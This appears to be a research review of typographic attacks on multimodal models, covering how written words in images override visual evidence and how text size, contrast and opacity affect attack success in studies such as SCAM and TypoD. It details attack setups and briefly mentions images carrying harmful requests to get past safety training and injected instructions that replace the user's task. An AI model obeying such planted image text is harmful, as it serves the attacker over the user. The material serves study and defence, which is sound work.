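# How the appearance and wording of text in an image affect multimodal models' answers

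## What it means for written text to win over the scene

A multimodal model is an AI system that accepts images as well as text. When writing in a picture names something other than what the picture shows, such a model will often answer a question about the picture with the thing named. The best-known case dates from March 2021 and involves CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, which the AI company OpenAI had announced two months earlier. OpenAI's researchers put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple and photographed it. CLIP classified the photograph as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that its confidence in this wrong answer was higher than in the right one without the label.

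In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause inside the network. They found neurons, the numerical units that make up a neural network, that each responded to one concept in several forms. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read, and suggested attacking it with text. In OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Multimodal neurons*, the researchers named this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

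*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measured how often written words change CLIP's classification of a picture. Software wrote a word at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The test counted a success when CLIP's top-ranked class changed to the intended one. "Trash" changed the class to waste container in 95.4% of the pictures, "shark" to great white shark in 62.2%, and "meow" to Siamese cat in 46.5%. In each case the writing altered less than 9% of the pixels. "Meow" is not the name of an animal, so a word's associations mattered as well as what it spells. The researchers compared these results with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP cannot take longer over a hard case, and it had a very high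 error rate on the Stroop pictures.

### How the two kinds of model reach an answer

CLIP is a contrastive model, which means that it compares images with captions and generates no text. Its text encoder turns a caption into a long list of numbers, and its vision encoder turns an image into a list of the same kind. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), a study of household robots that rely on CLIP, describes how OpenAI took 400 million image–caption pairs from the web and adjusted both encoders until the lists for a true pair pointed in similar directions and the lists for a mismatched pair did not. Cosine similarity measures this agreement by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the magnitudes of both lists, so that only direction counts. To classify a photograph, the user supplies a caption for every candidate ("a photo of an apple",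 "a photo of an iPod") and takes the one with the highest score.

This procedure means that the label on the apple can affect the answer. The model turns the whole photograph into a single list of numbers, which training has aligned with language. Visible writing pushes the list towards captions that contain the same word, while the fruit pushes it towards "apple". Iranmanesh and Liu describe the text and the purely visual evidence as competing for the final score. A caption such as "an apple with a note on it" could win only if it were among the candidates.

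A multimodal assistant, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or LLaVA, is a chat model that takes images and text and answers in text. It also has a vision encoder, but passes the encoder's output to a language model, which writes the reply. Most recent encoders first cut the image into patches, small squares of perhaps 14 by 14 pixels, and compute features for each. *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes a simple example. The encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and produces 1,024 numbers for each patch. One further layer converts these numbers into the form in which the language model GPT-J receives words. GPT-J then continues from the converted patches as it would from the opening of a text.

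The assistant therefore has the features from the apple patches and the note patches together with the user's question. This design allows it to reply that the picture shows an apple with a label on it. It can still make the same mistake as CLIP, partly because developers often take its vision encoder from a contrastive model.

### Isolating the written word

To attribute an answer to the written word, an experimenter needs a text–image conflict, a case in which the word and the depicted scene support different answers to the same question. In an experiment from the blog post *Pixels still beat text*, the two agreed. Pasting the correct handwritten class name onto each test image of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. The labels clearly had an effect, but for any picture that CLIP had already classified correctly, the second correct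 answer could have come from either the object or the label.

Text and scene can also conflict when nobody intends to deceive. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Holland, Michigan, where the signs may suggest the Netherlands while the rest of the scene suggests North America. Whether a model should rely on the text also depends on the question, since someone who asks what a sign says wants the model to read it. RIO-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that Li and colleagues discuss, uses versions of the same scene to test whether a model can tell when to read the text and when to ignore it.

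The cleanest comparison so far is SCAM, a dataset of deliberate conflicts. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photographs, each of an object beside a sticky note on which somebody had written an unrelated English word by hand. Nine people took them with different phones, in homes, shops and traffic, and the collection covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words, from everyday nouns to phrases such as "no left turn". Every photograph exists in three versions:

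- SCAM is the photograph as taken, with the handwritten word.
- NoSCAM is the same photograph with the word painted over in the colour of the note.
- SynthSCAM is the same photograph with the word put back by software, in the font Roboto and in the original ink colour.

The note stays in the picture in every version. The paper, object, lighting and camera are identical in SCAM and NoSCAM, so a difference in results between them comes from the writing. SynthSCAM tests whether software-made text, which most studies use because it is easy to produce, has an effect comparable to that of real handwriting.

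Westerhoff and colleagues have both contrastive models and assistants choose between the name of the object in the image and the word written there. For a contrastive model, they compute the image's similarity to each of the two, averaged over 32 caption phrasings, and take the higher score as the model's answer. In their example, a photograph of a clock beside a note reading "taxi" scores 12.4% for "clock" and 87.6% for "taxi". They ask an assistant "What entity is depicted in the image?", give it the options "clock" and "taxi", marked (a) and (b), and tell it to reply with the letter only. They randomly alternated which option came first, in case a model favoured one letter, and fewer than 1% of replies broke the format.

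The test is easy when the word is covered: nearly every model in the paper's main table scores above 97% on this version, NoSCAM. With the word visible, the 99 contrastive models lose 26 percentage points on average. Some scores fall below 50%, the level expected from guessing: 33.85% for ViT-L-14-336, one of OpenAI's CLIP models, and 39.50% for an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA assistant that uses the same model as its vision encoder. General confusion could only lower accuracy to 50%, so the word must be pulling these models toward the wrong answer.

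However, listing "taxi" as an option introduces the misleading answer, which an open question such as "what is this?" would not mention. Results from two-option tests may therefore not carry over to open questions.

### Accuracy drop and text-following rate

Studies often use two measures. The accuracy drop is the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls when the misleading word is added to the same images. The text-following rate is the share of conflict images on which the model gives the answer that the written word names. Security researchers usually call this the attack success rate.

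Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gives free-form answers about 100 images and gets 95 right when the word is absent. With the word present, it gets 60 right, names the written word on 30 and gives some other wrong answer on 10. Accuracy drops by 35 points, and the text-following rate is 30%. The remaining five points of the drop come from those other wrong answers, which rose from 5 to 10. In these cases the writing caused an error, but the assistant didn't give the written word as its answer.

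| Invented counts per 100 images | Right | Gives the word's answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, word absent | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Free answer, word present | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Two options, word absent | 95 | 5 | not possible |
| Two options, word present | 60 | 40 | not possible |

With two options, the third column disappears because every wrong answer is the word's answer, even when no word is visible. The drop in accuracy therefore equals the rise in the word's answer, which in the table is 35, from 5 to 40. The raw following rate, 40%, is slightly higher because it includes the five images that the model would have got wrong anyway. On real data, the gap between the following rate and the accuracy drop is small when the test is easy. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 99.48% on NoSCAM and 96.82% on SCAM, a drop of 2.67 points, and its following rate was about 3.2%.

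When a question has many possible answers, a drop in accuracy can overstate or understate how often misleading content pulls a model to the planted answer. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, added misleading speech and on-screen text to videos, then compared how often a model gave the planted answer before and after. One of their tests has 49 possible labels. In the speech condition, PandaGPT's accuracy on questions about the visuals fell from 28.75% to 18.54%, but it gave the planted label only 0.76% of the time, so the drop came almost entirely from other mistakes. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the planted label rose from 0% to 24.27% of answers, while accuracy fell by only 12.85 points. The planted label also replaced answers that were already wrong, and by subtraction, other mistakes fell from 23.3% of answers to 11.9%.

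Li and colleagues gave models no list of answers to choose from. They asked 20 multimodal models for the coordinates at which a photograph was taken, and used an image-editing model to change the signs in it. When the new text pointed to a different place, the median error, which is the equivalent of an accuracy drop, grew from 282 to 1,347 kilometres. They measured following by the share of guesses within 50 kilometres of the place named in the planted text, which ranged from 6.5% to 20.1% across models. Many guesses got worse without landing near that place, although every model's guesses moved towards it on average. Unrelated text with no planted place added 959 kilometres to the average error compared with the same scene with its text removed, against 1,577 for conflicting text. SCAM has no unrelated-text condition, so its accuracy drops cannot separate the effect of a word's meaning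 from the effect of writing being present at all, except where a score falls below chance.

### Reading, attention and belief

A property of a written word can change how often the word wins by affecting reading, attention or belief. None of these terms implies a mind. Reading means legibility, or whether the particular model can transcribe the word correctly. Attention means salience, or how strongly the word stands out from its surroundings, whether or not anyone can read it. Belief means how much weight the word, once transcribed, has in the answer as evidence about the scene.

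A word that a model cannot recognize will hardly steer it towards the word's meaning. In a multiple-choice test with speech, Chen and Ghadiyaram found that Qwen3-Omni-30B's rate of planted answers rose from 14.35% to 61.39%, while PandaGPT's went from 25.27% to 25.75%. They attributed PandaGPT's result to poor speech recognition rather than robustness. A low following rate may therefore mean only that the model failed to recognize the words. Patch size may matter for the same reason. Two contrastive models of the same size class and with the same training data scored 74.68% on SCAM with 32-pixel patches and 69.16% with 16-pixel patches, and Westerhoff and colleagues found that smaller patches were generally associated with greater susceptibility. Finer patches might resolve letters better, but the comparison does not include a transcription test to check this.

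Attention is harder to pin down, partly because the word also has a technical meaning. Attention heads are network components that pass information from some parts of the input to others. Iranmanesh and Liu summarise work that traced CLIP's sensitivity to writing to particular heads in the later layers of its vision encoder, which move information from the patches with text into the summary of the whole image. Switching those heads off made CLIP more resistant to written text without retraining, although some errors remained. This work identifies a route by which a word reaches the answer but gives little evidence about which words take it most often. Finding that out requires comparing words that are equally legible and differ only in how much they stand out.

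The best evidence that following text in an image is separate from reading it comes from models that read text better but are misled by it less often. Westerhoff and colleagues report that larger language models in the LLaVA family raised scores on both text-reading benchmarks and SCAM. With the same vision encoder, the 7-billion-parameter version got 58.43% right on SCAM and the 34-billion version got 84.85%. If reading ability alone decided the outcome, the model that reads better should have been easier to mislead. Size is not the whole explanation, since the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision got only 71.01%, and these models differ in training as well as size.

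Giving some weight to writing is sensible, since all 20 assistants that Li and colleagues tested were better at working out where photographs were taken with the original signs in place than with the signs removed. It may also matter whether the writing is presented as the answer. Chen and Ghadiyaram's planted speech named an object in one test and consisted of "The answer is", followed by one of the options, in another. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the planted answer 0.76% of the time in the first test, up from 0.15% without the planted speech, and 43.41% of the time in the second, up from 9.53%. The second test was also harder and used multiple choice, so the wording doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, announcing an answer comes close to giving an instruction, and some text in images is an outright instruction. The survey of earlier attacks in *QuISE* (2026) includes pictures of harmful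 requests, made to get past a model's safety training, and pictures with a task that replaces the user's own. Those attacks depend on the model obeying the text. A sticky note reading "taxi" beside a clock contains no instruction, so the only issue is how much it counts as evidence.

Researchers have varied six properties of the written word:

- its size in the image;
- its contrast with the background, its opacity and its colour;
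- its position;
- its form, which may be handwriting or print, and either overlaid text (words that software adds to a finished image) or scene text (words physically present in the photographed scene);
- its language and script;
- its plausibility, meaning how well it fits the scene as a possible answer or as writing one would expect there.

Size and contrast could affect both how well a model reads the text and how much attention it gives it, so their effects are hard to interpret. For example, accuracy on SCAM falls as the note takes up more of the picture, and either mechanism would produce that result. An unfamiliar script could stop a model from reading the word at all. The effect of plausibility is the easiest to isolate, because an experimenter can swap one word for another in the same font, size and position, changing only the wording.

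## Size of the writing

Researchers who vary the size of a written word measure it in three ways, and the same word can be large by one measure and small by another.

- Font size is the height of the type in pixels, as it stands in the image file. The letters are somewhat smaller than this number suggests, because capitals usually fill only about 70% of it. Some studies give the font size in points, whose length in pixels depends on the drawing software.
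- Share of the image is the fraction of the picture that the writing takes up. Some researchers measure the area, while others divide the font size by the length of the image's shorter side.
- Height in patches is the number of patches that the type spans from top to bottom, after software has resized the image for the vision encoder.

To get from font size to height in patches, multiply by the factor by which the image shrinks and divide by the side of a patch:

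height in patches = font size × (image side after resizing ÷ original side) ÷ patch side

LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 assistant, encodes images at 336 by 336 pixels in patches of 14 by 14. A word 15 pixels tall in an image of that size is about 1.1 patches tall. If the same word appears in a photograph 1,344 pixels wide, the software shrinks the photograph to a quarter of its width before encoding it, which leaves the word 3.75 pixels tall, or about a quarter of a patch. The font size is the same in both files, but the word's height is 4.5% of the image's width in the first and 1.1% in the second.

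An encoder with this fixed input always has 24 patches along each side, so a word's height in patches is 24 times its share of the side. For such a model the two measures rank any set of words in the same order, and the font size in the original file has no separate effect. The measures can rank words differently when the comparison covers models with different input or patch sizes. They can also do so for newer assistants that keep large images at full size, because a word of a given font size then covers the same number of patches in any photograph but a smaller share of the side in a larger one.

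### Which measure predicts what a model can read

Only the resized image reaches the encoder, so the height of text in patches should best predict whether a model can read it. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, tested this on seven current models with an "eye exam". They printed random five-character codes on a small white label, with capitals from 4 to 128 pixels tall, and placed the label on plain grey backgrounds from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. A thick red ring marked the label so that models hardly had to search for it. Vohra and Xu define the readable size as the height at which a model gets half of the codes exactly right.

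Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read capitals 4.2 pixels tall on the smallest background but needed 12.0 pixels on the largest, which Anthropic's service shrinks to roughly 2,200 pixels wide. Vohra and Xu then measured the height in tokens, the units these services use to count an image. For most of the models, a token is a square patch, 28 pixels wide for Claude and 32 for the OpenAI and Qwen models. In tokens, the results from the four backgrounds were much closer together for Claude and for OpenAI's models. Height in tokens also fitted the readings better than height in original pixels wherever a service shrinks images.

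Claude's older, stricter size limit allowed a more direct check of the effect of shrinking. On large images, the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so if only shrinking mattered, text would need to be 1.74 times as large to be readable under the old limit. On the largest background, the ratio was 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5 and 1.73 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. On the next largest, it was about 1.55 for both, less than predicted.

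Two other results don't fit so well. Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters as small as 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest background and 0.06 of a token tall on the largest. Vohra and Xu infer that Google's service packs more image detail into each token of a large picture, which would make the token a poor unit for measuring readable size in Gemini. The result for the open model Qwen3.8-27B is harder to explain. Its host doesn't shrink the three smaller backgrounds, so the letters reached the model at their original size, yet the readable size grew from 5.4 pixels on the first to 9.0 on the third. Letters of the same size made up a smaller share of the larger pictures, though.

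Vohra and Xu found a similar hint with real photographs. They asked 601 questions about small details in large photographs, and Claude received 304 of the photographs at full size. Cutting these 304 into tiles and sending the tiles along with an overview still raised accuracy, by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. They believe this is partly because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph. A word's height in patches is the best single predictor, but its share of the image seems to matter as well.

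The patch is only a unit of measurement here, since models can read letters smaller than a patch. For example, 4.2 pixels is 0.15 of a Claude token. Below half the readable size, no model read any code correctly. The eye exam tests whether a model can read a word of a given size. It doesn't test whether the model would follow the word, because the exam contains no scene for the code to contradict.

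### Five font sizes in TypoD

For how often a word of a given size wins, the most detailed measurements come from older assistants. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, built a dataset called TypoD from 1,570 ordinary images with multiple-choice questions. It has four tasks:

- naming the object (500 images)
- naming the colour of an object (190)
- counting objects (380)
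- answering a question that needs general knowledge (500)

For each image, the researchers picked a wrong answer at random, such as another object, colour or number, and used software to print it on the picture. They varied one factor at a time, testing five font sizes from 3 to 15 pixels, five levels of opacity, 23 colours and 16 positions in a four-by-four grid. This produced 76,930 altered images. The model had to reply with the letter of an option.

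The size test covers LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two assistants with CLIP-type encoders. The baseline is their accuracy on the same tasks without added text.

| Correct answers (%) | No text | 3 px | 6 px | 9 px | 12 px | 15 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, objects | 97.8 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, colours | 89.5 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 67.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, counting | 74.4 | 73.7 | 72.4 | 49.2 | 38.4 | 35.3 |
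| LLaVA-1.5, general knowledge | 88.3 | 87.7 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 51.9 | 48.5 |
| InstructBLIP, objects | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 94.8 | 72.8 | 62.2 |
| InstructBLIP, colours | 86.8 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 76.4 | 58.6 |
| InstructBLIP, counting | 84.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 64.5 | 54.7 |
| InstructBLIP, general knowledge | 83.3 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 64.6 | 54.1 |

As the writing gets larger, accuracy mostly drops sharply within a narrow range of sizes. On the counting task, LLaVA-1.5 stays within two points of its baseline up to 6 pixels, loses 23 points between 6 and 9, and then falls more slowly. Its accuracy on colours and general knowledge also drops sharply between 6 and 9 pixels. InstructBLIP's accuracy hardly changes up to 9 pixels, then drops by 16 to 22 points between 9 and 12 on three of the four tasks. On colours, its largest loss comes between 12 and 15. Most of LLaVA-1.5's loss occurs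 by 9 pixels, but InstructBLIP's accuracy is still falling at 15, the largest size tested, so the data do not show where it levels off.

The different breaking points may result from the encoders' input sizes. Cheng and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5's encoder as the 336-pixel version of CLIP-L and InstructBLIP's simply as CLIP-L, whose standard input is 224 pixels. If InstructBLIP used that standard input, it received images at two-thirds the width and height that LLaVA-1.5 did, so a word had to be 1.5 times as large in the file to span as many patches. LLaVA-1.5's break between 6 and 9 pixels would then correspond to one between 9 and 13.5 pixels for InstructBLIP, close to the observed break. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two assistants also have different language models and connect them to the encoder in different ways.

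On objects, LLaVA-1.5 lost 16.6 points to words in 3-pixel type. This is odd because capitals at that size would be about two pixels tall, too small for letters to differ clearly from one another. Either something other than the word's meaning lowered the model's accuracy, or the printed words were larger than their nominal size. The paper's prose gives the loss at 6 pixels as 11%, but its detailed results list 36.8 points. The 11% figure probably comes from the opacity results, which include an 11-point loss.

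Cheng and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the model answered with the printed word, so some of the added errors may have been other wrong answers. Also, a text size in pixels corresponds to a fixed height in patches only if all the images are the same size. Many ImageNet photographs are larger than 336 pixels on a side, so their text would have been smaller than its nominal size when it reached LLaVA-1.5.

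Because larger text did more damage, the researchers used 15-pixel text for their other comparisons, in opaque white and placed in the second row and second column of the grid. Averaged over the four tasks, LLaVA-1.5 lost 42.3 points at this setting and InstructBLIP lost 27.1. LLaVA-1.6 lost 32.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter language model and 16.3 with a 34-billion-parameter one, while MiniGPT4-v2 lost only 5.5. Text of this size therefore harms some models much more than others, even among systems of the same period.

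### Note area and patch size in SCAM

SCAM tests the effect of size on real handwriting, using photographs of sticky notes. Westerhoff and colleagues recorded by hand the percentage of each picture that the note covers, before software padded the photographs to squares and reduced them to 512 by 512 pixels. Average accuracy across their 99 contrastive models falls as the note gets larger. They describe the correlation as strong and consistent with TypoD.

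However, the photos don't show the same object with the same word on both a small and a large note, so other things change along with the note's area. A note looks larger when the camera is closer to it, and the object beside it may take up less of the frame. The note's area is also only a rough proxy for letter size, since a phrase such as "no left turn" needs smaller writing than a short noun on the same note. The models could nearly always name the object once the researchers had covered the word, which makes it less likely that a poor view of the object explains the trend. A model can still recognise an object easily when the word is covered but answer with the word when the writing is large.

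Writing of a given size spans more patches when the patches are smaller. A square note that covers 4% of the picture, or a fifth of its width, is 45 pixels wide in an encoder's 224-pixel input. That is 1.4 patches if they are 32 pixels wide and 2.8 if they are 16. The SCAM results include six pairs of ViT-B encoders that have the same architecture and training data but differ in patch size. In five of the six, the model with 16-pixel patches scored lower than the one with 32-pixel patches. The gap was 5.5 points for models trained on the web collection LAION-2B, about 11 for DataComp, 18 and 19 for two collections called MetaCLIP, and 21 for OpenAI's own data. In the LAION-400M pair, the model with smaller patches scored higher, at 68.9% compared with 63.5%.

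Westerhoff and colleagues based their conclusion about patch size on the LAION-2B pair and four larger models with 14-pixel patches, trained on the same dataset. Three of the four scored between 61.9% and 63.0%, below both ViT-B models. The exception, ViT-bigG-14, scored 70.9%, higher than the ViT-B model with 16-pixel patches.

Scores also vary noticeably between training runs. Two versions of the encoder ViT-g-14, with the same patch size and training data (LAION-2B), scored 69.3% and 61.9%. This gap is larger than the one between 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches on the same data.

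Enlarging the input while keeping the patch size fixed also spreads a word over more patches, but the results are mixed. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 fell from 40.1% to 33.9% when its input grew from 224 to 336 pixels. With the same change, two of three models from another CLIP family, CLIPA, fell by about four points and the third rose by two. SigLIP's ViT-B-16 rose from 81.4% with the standard input to 85.7% with a 512-pixel one. A larger input also spreads the object over more patches, so it doesn't necessarily favour the word. Patch size seems to matter for many CLIP models, but the number of patches a word covers is not enough to predict whether it will override the object.

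### Misleading overlays on AI-image detectors

Later work set text size as a share of the picture, which makes images of different dimensions comparable. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested seven models on judging whether a picture is a real photograph or AI-generated: three specialised detectors, the open models Qwen3.8-24B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and the commercial assistants GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 2,500 pictures from the Ivy-Fake collection and 1,909 from GenImage. On each picture they put four kinds of misleading overlay, which suggested that a real picture was AI-generated or the reverse, and a control overlay of unrelated words. An overlay succeeded when it reversed a verdict that the model had got right on the unaltered picture.

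The font size in the main experiments was 0.06 of the image's shorter side. For the size test, Lee and colleagues used fractions of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10, which come to about 10, 20, 31 and 51 pixels on an image whose shorter side is 512. They ran it on two specialised detectors, Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++, and on 200 pictures that both had judged correctly. Averaged over the four kinds of overlay and both directions, the success rates were as follows:

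| Font size as a fraction of the shorter side | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful overlays (%) | 22.7 | 32.4 | 34.3 | 36.6 |

The first doubling of the font size added almost ten points, while the increase from 0.04 to 0.10 added only about four. The pattern holds for each detector separately. The figure for 0.10 is the least certain of the four because overlays often failed to render properly at that size, and it's unclear what the rate would be if they had all rendered correctly.

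If TypoD's images were about 336 pixels on a side, its fonts ranged from about 0.01 to 0.045 of the side length, and most of its steep drops fall between 0.02 and 0.04. Lee and colleagues found their largest gain in the same range. The agreement is loose because the models and questions were different, but both studies suggest that the effect grows quickly over a narrow range of small sizes and then more slowly.

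The size test doesn't include unrelated words as a control, so it can't show how much of the rise comes from the meaning of the larger text and how much from the text covering or disturbing more of the picture. At the standard size on the full Ivy-Fake set, unrelated words reversed 21.5% of Ivy-xDetector's correct verdicts on AI-generated pictures and 25.4% of Veritas++'s, but under 2% of either model's correct verdicts on real pictures.

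To separate the effect of a word's share of the image from that of its pixel count, Lee and colleagues also shrank the finished pictures, overlay included, to as little as half their width. At the smallest size, this halved the font size in pixels but left the word's share unchanged. The success rate rose. Shrinking also caused mistakes on pictures without overlays, so the researchers attributed the rise to weaker visual evidence rather than stronger text. Still, a word at 0.06 of the side evidently has more pixels than it needs, and removing some of them did not protect the detectors.

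Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), from the group behind TypoD, also tested text size in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, using text that tells a model what to answer instead of merely naming something. They printed these instructions at 8, 12, 16 and 20 points on pictures with questions about category, colour, quantity and size, and counted a success only when the reply exactly matched the planted answer. Among the open models that followed the text at all, from the InternVL, Ovis and Qwen2.5-VL families, 16 and 20 points generally worked better than 8 and 12. The success rate on LLaVA-1.6 stayed near zero, which shows that enlarging the text has little effect on a model that tends not to follow it. The same model family had lost many points to single words in TypoD, so LLaVA-1.6 could probably see the instructions.

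### Assistants that keep large images

LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every photograph to 336 pixels, which destroys much of the small print. Current assistants shrink photographs far less. According to Vohra and Xu, Claude receives a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, a common size for phone cameras, at 2,212 by 1,659 pixels. Gemini 3.8 Flash seems to keep about 2,300 pixels along the long side, while GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol receive the full photograph by default.

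If a shop sign in such a photograph has letters 60 pixels tall, LLaVA-1.5 would receive them 5 pixels tall, about a third of a patch. Claude would receive them 33 pixels tall, or 1.2 of its tokens, and GPT-6.1 Sol would receive them at the full 60 pixels, nearly two patches. The letters take up the same share of the picture for all three, so share alone is a poor basis for comparing models from different years.

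At default settings, the eye exam gave these readable sizes, measured as the height of a capital letter in the original image:

| Readable height (px), by long side of the image | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
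| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

A 15-pixel font in a 1,344-pixel photograph has capitals about 10 pixels tall. LLaVA-1.5 would shrink them to under 3 pixels, but all the models in the table would probably read them. The size below which a misleading word is harmless has therefore very likely fallen since TypoD, at least so far as it depends on whether a model can read the word. The newer studies mostly don't vary size in a way that would show whether current assistants follow small misleading words they can read. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 only at the standard font size. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) overlays contradictory sentences on videos for a benchmark of 6,057 samples, but the variations it describes are in placement and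 font colour.

Some evidence on recent models shows that image resolution can determine which of two texts a model reads. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent closed models on 300 images in which one text, drawn in sharp outlines, lies on top of another in soft shading. Human participants could read both. At 512 by 512 pixels, most of the models read the outlined text almost as well as people do but hardly ever recovered the whole shaded text. At 64 by 64 pixels, neither models nor people could read the outlined text, and the models extracted the shaded text with high accuracy. Shrinking an image removes fine outlines but preserves broad shapes. A model's resizing rule could similarly determine whether a small label or a large blurred sign in a photograph can influence its answer.

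Type size also matters when the model is supposed to read the text. The benchmark *VISTA-Bench* (2026) presents exam questions as pictures of text, at sizes from 9 to 64 points. Very small type lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B was relatively robust on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but its results still varied with type size, even though nothing else in the picture competed with the text.

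Models are also bad at reporting how large text is. According to *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly classed 90.3% of texts between 48 and 64 points as extra large, but got only 35.5% of the medium ones right. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0% on the extra-large texts because they kept answering "large". A model's answer can evidently depend on a word's size even when the model can't name that size, so asking it whether a label is prominent is not a reliable check.

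When an assistant can zoom, the size of the writing changes during the task. Vohra and Xu tested a two-step method in which the model first names the region it needs, then receives a crop of that region from the original photograph alongside an overview. Letters 40 pixels tall in an 8,000-pixel photograph are about 11 pixels tall in the version Claude receives. In a crop 2,000 pixels wide, which Claude's service doesn't need to shrink, they stay 40 pixels tall and take up four times as much of the width. Zooming raised the Claude and Gemini models' accuracy on questions about small details by 8.6 to 14.9 points. Those questions contained no planted contradictions, and a crop around a sign would enlarge a misleading word as much as a helpful one.

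## Contrast, opacity and colour

Even large letters are hard to read when they nearly match their background. Four terms describe how the two can differ.

- Luminance contrast is a difference in brightness. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Green light counts for about 72% of it, red for 21% and blue for 7%, because human eyes respond to them unequally. Web designers express the contrast between two colours as a ratio: (luminance of the lighter + 0.05) ÷ (luminance of the darker + 0.05). The ratio is 1 for identical colours and 21 for black on white.
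- ΔE ("delta E") is the overall distance between two colours, including differences that leave brightness unchanged. The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) gives each colour three coordinates: lightness (L\*), position between green and red (a\*) and position between blue and yellow (b\*). In the 1976 version, ΔE = √(ΔL\*² + Δa\*² + Δb\*²), which puts black and white 100 apart.
- Opacity is the weight that software gives to the letters when it blends them into a picture. Each pixel of a letter becomes opacity × text colour + (1 − opacity) × background colour.
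- Hue is what makes a colour red, yellow or blue, whatever its lightness. It is an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°.

Experimenters can rarely change contrast, opacity or colour alone. On a white wall, changing the text from pure blue to pure yellow changes its hue, but it also cuts the luminance contrast from 8.6 to 1.07, which is almost no contrast. On a black wall, the same change raises the contrast from 2.4 to 19.6. Measured by ΔE, however, yellow can be far from white. The 1976 formula puts the distance at 97, almost as far as black is from white, because it gives differences in colour as much weight as differences in lightness. A revision from 2000 reduces the distance to about 31.

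Opacity has the same problem. White letters at 20% opacity on a mid-grey surface (value 100 on the 0-to-255 scale) have a value of 131 and a contrast of about 1.6. Fully opaque white letters on a pale wall of value 220 have a contrast of only 1.4, so they are harder to see than the letters at 20% opacity.

### How faint a misleading word can be

Cheng and colleagues printed TypoD's wrong answers at five levels of opacity. The table shows the share of questions each assistant still answered correctly.

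| Correct answers (%) | No text | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, objects | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.8 | 50.8 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, colours | 89.5 | 69.5 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, counting | 74.4 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 47.6 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, general knowledge | 88.3 | 78.9 | 64.2 | 56.9 | 51.9 | 48.5 |
| InstructBLIP, objects | 97.8 | 94.8 | 88.1 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 61.6 |
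| InstructBLIP, colours | 86.8 | 76.3 | 71.1 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 56.3 |
| InstructBLIP, counting | 84.2 | 76.3 | 71.9 | 66.8 | 58.7 | 52.1 |
| InstructBLIP, general knowledge | 83.3 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 67.0 | 57.8 | 52.1 |

Accuracy never rises as the text becomes more opaque, but the pattern of decline depends on the task. On counting, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy falls fairly steadily from 66.3% at 20% opacity to 35.3% at full opacity. On objects, the faintest text barely lowers accuracy, which then drops 36 points between 40% and 60% opacity. On colours, accuracy is already down 20 points at 20% opacity and falls only ten more after that.

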